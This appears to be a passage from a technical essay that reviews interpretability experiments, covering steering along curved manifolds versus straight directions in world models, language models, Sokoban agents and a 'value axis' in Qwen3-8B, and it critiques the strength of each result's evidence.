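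Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, describe the experiment in detail. An encoder turns each image into 64 numbers. A recurrent network combines them with the action and its memory of earlier steps, and a decoder draws the predicted image. The researchers collected latent states from 100 drives, sorted them into 100 bins by the car's true position, averaged each bin and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the latent state from position −0.4 to position 0.4 in two ways:

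- *Along the curve.* The car in the decoded images moved smoothly through the positions in between.
- *Along a straight line.* The car became blurred or ambiguously placed, then jumped to its destination. Goodfire also describes straight lines that happen to cross another part of the curve, where the car jumps to the position belonging to that part.

The curve bends until its ends almost meet, because the encoder gives similar latent states to the wall on the left and the goal on the right. Distant positions can therefore be close in the latent space. Across 1,225 pairs of positions, the straight-line distance between latent states correlated at only 0.06 with the distance along the corresponding curve of outputs.

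A linear probe would not have revealed the problem. One such probe predicted the car's position with an $R^2$ of about 0.95. But a linear probe's output changes at a constant rate along any straight line in latent space, so it would have indicated a car moving steadily from −0.4 to 0.4 while the decoder produced a blurred image.

The decoded images are good evidence because the decoder is part of the trained network. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The "outputs" used to compute them are probabilities over positions, not images. The researchers calculated these probabilities from the distance between the encoder's latent state and points on the fitted curve. Distances along the latent curve and along the output curve had a correlation of 0.99, but that is much less surprising when one curve is computed from the other.

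### The case for shape

In this example, position corresponds to a place along the string, not to any of the 64 latent axes or any other straight direction. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the right units for explaining a network are intrinsic coordinates, the numbers that locate a point within a curve or surface. This fits the rotation argument, because rotating the latent space turns the whole string but leaves each point's place along it unchanged.

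Language models provide better evidence, because their output probabilities don't depend on the fitted curve. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* uses questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the seven answers form a loop in calendar order. Moving the activation around the loop shifts the model's answer from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. Moving it in a straight line across the loop makes the answer jump, and partway across, the model gives substantial probability to words that aren't days.

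Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each path moved the model's answers from those it gives without edits. They also ran the test in reverse, starting from a straight line and adjusting the activations until the answers followed their natural sequence. They then scored how closely the adjusted path matched the fitted curve, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Answers | Deviation, straight path | Deviation, curved path | Match, straight path | Match, adjusted path |
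|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The comparison of deviations is flawed because the straight edits replaced the model's whole activation at that layer, while the curved edits changed only its 64 main components and left the rest of the prompt's information in place. Some of the disruption may therefore come from what the straight edits erased. The reverse test doesn't have this problem, and it also favours the curve, though the result for ages is less clear.

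### Labels and sheets

The mountain car study involved one known factor, position, and the researchers supplied its label by sorting the images by true position before fitting a curve. If they had sorted by velocity, they would probably have fitted a different curve through the same cloud of points. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes a later method for finding curved shapes without supervision, but a person would still have to work out what each shape represents.

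With more than one factor, the shape alone may not determine the coordinates, because a sheet has many possible pairs of coordinates, while a curve has only one natural coordinate, apart from its direction and scale. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama long random walks over a 5×5 grid of unrelated words, and its activations came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid. Moving along one coordinate changed the predicted row but not the column, and moving along the other did the reverse.

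However, the researchers themselves had chosen the rows and columns as the sheet's coordinates. The diagonals $x+y$ and $x-y$ describe the same sheet just as well, and moving along them should be just as smooth. The rotation ambiguity therefore remains, but it now applies to the coordinates on the sheet instead of the axes of the latent space.

The network in the mountain car example also had to represent position, because it couldn't have produced the next image otherwise. An agent trained on value might arrange the same situations differently. The car has to back up the left slope to gain enough momentum to climb the right one, so the number of remaining steps can fall while the car moves away from the goal. A curve ordered by value could pass through the same position several times, at different speeds.

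### Editing a simulator of Breakout

Zhang probed two world models of Atari games, IRIS and DIAMOND, and also edited IRIS. IRIS turns each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates frames by gradually removing noise. Linear probes read the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an $R^2$ of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. For the paddle, the probes reached at least 0.999 in both models, but so did a probe on the raw pixels, so only the ball's scores suggest that the models had extracted something.

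The reported edits cover only one layer of IRIS, on Breakout. Zhang pushed the latent state along the probe directions for the ball and the paddle and measured how much the predicted symbols changed, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For both objects, the size of the change correlated with the size of the push at 0.97. At the largest reported push, the change was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball.

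Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions, but the correlation between edit size and KL divergence is poor evidence for that. For small edits in almost any direction, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's size. If the sizes are evenly spread from zero upwards, the correlation between a size and its square is 0.97. KL divergence also shows only that the prediction changed, not whether the ball moved in the predicted frame. Decoding the edited predictions into images would show whether it moved, and random edits of equal size would show whether other directions have a similar effect. So far, researchers have only probed DIAMOND's latent states, not edited them.

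### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a proper test for a reward-trained agent, because the researchers predicted a specific behaviour and checked for it. They examined an agent that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban without an explicit model of its environment. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. For each square of the 8×8 board, each of the agent's three layers keeps 32 numbers in memory.

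Linear probes could use a square's 32 numbers to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They could also predict that either event would never happen. Over the whole board, the predictions form routes that look like a plan.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind, alongside the rates for random vectors of similar length.

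| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For the agent's route, the random vectors' results had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some of the vectors must have diverted the agent often. Perhaps disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to divert it. The box's route in the third layer is the most convincing case, because random vectors almost never worked there. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan the probes read also changed to the long route.

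The edits changed a plan, which differs from an environment factor because where a box will go next depends on the agent's policy as well as on the board. A person can still name the variable, and the agent acts on it.

### A direction for being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for something like a value function in the language model Qwen3-8B. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. Once the player has worked out the rule, each new paragraph first satisfies it at some point in the text. The "value axis" is the average difference between the model's activations after and before that point.

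This direction is an axis only in a loose sense, because the researchers constructed it and it needn't match any of the model's own coordinates. In layers 21 and 22, it separated text before success from text after success for 25 new rules. A randomly chosen piece of text from after success scored higher than one from before more than 95% of the time.

Moving the activations along this direction had consistent effects:

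- *Confidence.* After a push towards high value, the model more often said that its partial solution to a competition mathematics problem would turn out to be correct. When the researchers asked whether it would be incorrect, the model said yes less often, so the edit wasn't simply making "yes" more likely.
- *Changing course.* High value made the model less likely to write phrases such as "Wait" and reconsider. Low value made it more likely to.
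- *Code.* High value led to shorter programs with fewer comments, while low value produced longer ones with rambling explanations.

However, when Jiang and colleagues applied the direction to one word in a list of options, the model did not pick that word more often. A related direction, computed by contrasting paragraphs before and after the first positive feedback, did raise the selection rate, from 37.7% to 44.1%. The value axis seems to affect whether the model persists with what it is doing, rather than which option it picks.

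Later training can also attach value to something irrelevant. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer one particular word. The preferred word then ranked highest on the value axis in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When 20 of these copies were asked to use their preferred word in the names of a program's functions and variables, they wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as if someone had pushed them towards high value. So even if we know that a direction represents expected success, we can't tell from an unusually high reading whether the cause is a good solution or a favourite word.

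### Axes, directions or shapes

These experiments bear on a disagreement about what must be meaningful in a latent space for it to count as interpretable. One view is that individual axes should represent factors. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) offers some support from another Sokoban network, in which particular channels represent the planned movements of boxes. On a 40×40 level, the original network's plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Adjusting the network's weights let the plan extend further, and the network solved the level. Individual axes can therefore be meaningful in a reward-trained network, at least when its architecture treats channels separately. A bottleneck followed by an ordinary head puts no such pressure on factors to align with individual axes.

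Other experiments edit directions or subspaces, which can involve many axes at once. The edits to plans in Sokoban and to the value axis both worked this way. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same approach on robot policies that take images and instructions as input. It measured the average shifts in activation that reinforcement learning produced and added them to the original policy, which recovered 50%, 60% and 90% of the improvement on three sets of tasks. But the size of the edit mattered. On one set, adding half the shift raised the success rate from 82.8% to 88.2%, while adding twice the shift lowered it to 73.2%.

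Goodfire's view that the curved shape is the unit of meaning could explain why large edits fail, although large edits can also cause harm for other reasons. The view is also compatible with the success of small straight edits, since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. *PersonaManifold* (2026) compares straight and curved paths between personas in a language model and finds that they nearly coincide where the surface is locally flat.

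The loop of weekdays shows how quickly the difference can grow. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, a straight line between neighbouring days would stray from the circle by at most 10% of its radius, but a line between days three apart would stray by up to 78%. Moving along a straight line might therefore be adequate for changing Monday to Tuesday but not Monday to Thursday.

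Requiring meaningful axes seems too strict a test of whether an ordinary value-trained agent's latent space contains useful information, because a harmless rotation of the space can make the agent fail the test. The requirement is still reasonable for someone who wants to read or control each latent coordinate separately. Directions are easier to find and often work, but they can mislead over long distances. Curves work better over long distances, but fitting one takes more data and usually labels. If a value manifold is a sheet, as the plots with three latent axes suggest, its shape alone won't determine which two coordinates to name.

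### The same test on a value manifold

An experimenter could fit a curve through the Acrobot band and move the latent state along it, but the result would be much harder to interpret than a moving car. In the agents of Todorov and Sabatelli, the linear head returns only three action values, so an edit $\delta$ changes the value of action $a$ by exactly $u_a^\top \delta$. The experimenter can calculate this from the head's weights without running the agent. Unless the three weight vectors lie along one line, every nonzero edit changes at least one action value, so the head uses every direction in the plane.

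Straight paths would not produce anything like a garbled image either. Suppose two opposite torques have values of −30 and −32 in one situation, and −32 and −30 in its mirror image. Halfway along the straight line between the two situations, both torques have a value of −31. There may be no real situation with these values, but the output would not look wrong.

The output also can't show which factor an edit changed. On the 5×5 grid with one goal, raising the latent state $x+y$ from 3 to 4 lowers the value from 0.81 to 0.729, but the edit could correspond to a move right or a move up.

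One remedy is to train a decoder that turns latent states back into observations. The decoder would not be part of the agent, so it would have the same weaknesses as any other probe. It might also produce blurred images for a different reason than in the mountain car example. Five cells have $x+y=4$, and a decoder trained to minimise average squared error would output a mixture of all five, even though the latent state is ordinary.

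Matched real states would be more reliable. The experimenter could reuse the evenly sampled Acrobot states from the probe test, collect those that the encoder places near each point along the curve, and check what they have in common. If the elbow angle ranges over the full circle among the states near one point, moving to that point doesn't select an elbow angle. If the number of remaining steps is nearly constant among them, the edit has probably changed the agent's estimate of progress.

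To test a single axis, the experimenter could take two situations that differ only in the shoulder angle and replace the first latent number in one with its value from the other. If only that axis carries the shoulder angle, the change should reproduce the other situation's action values, and copying the second latent number instead should have no effect. Repeating this for each factor, across many pairs, would show how much each axis contributes to the head's response to that factor.

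Edits before the bottleneck could reveal information that the agent encodes but doesn't use. Since $B$ passes on only two combinations of the Acrobot encoder's 128 outputs, an edit along any of the remaining 126 independent directions satisfies $B^\top \delta = 0$ and cannot change any action value. If a probe could read the elbow's velocity only from those directions, the velocity would be present in the encoder's output but would not affect the agent's actions.
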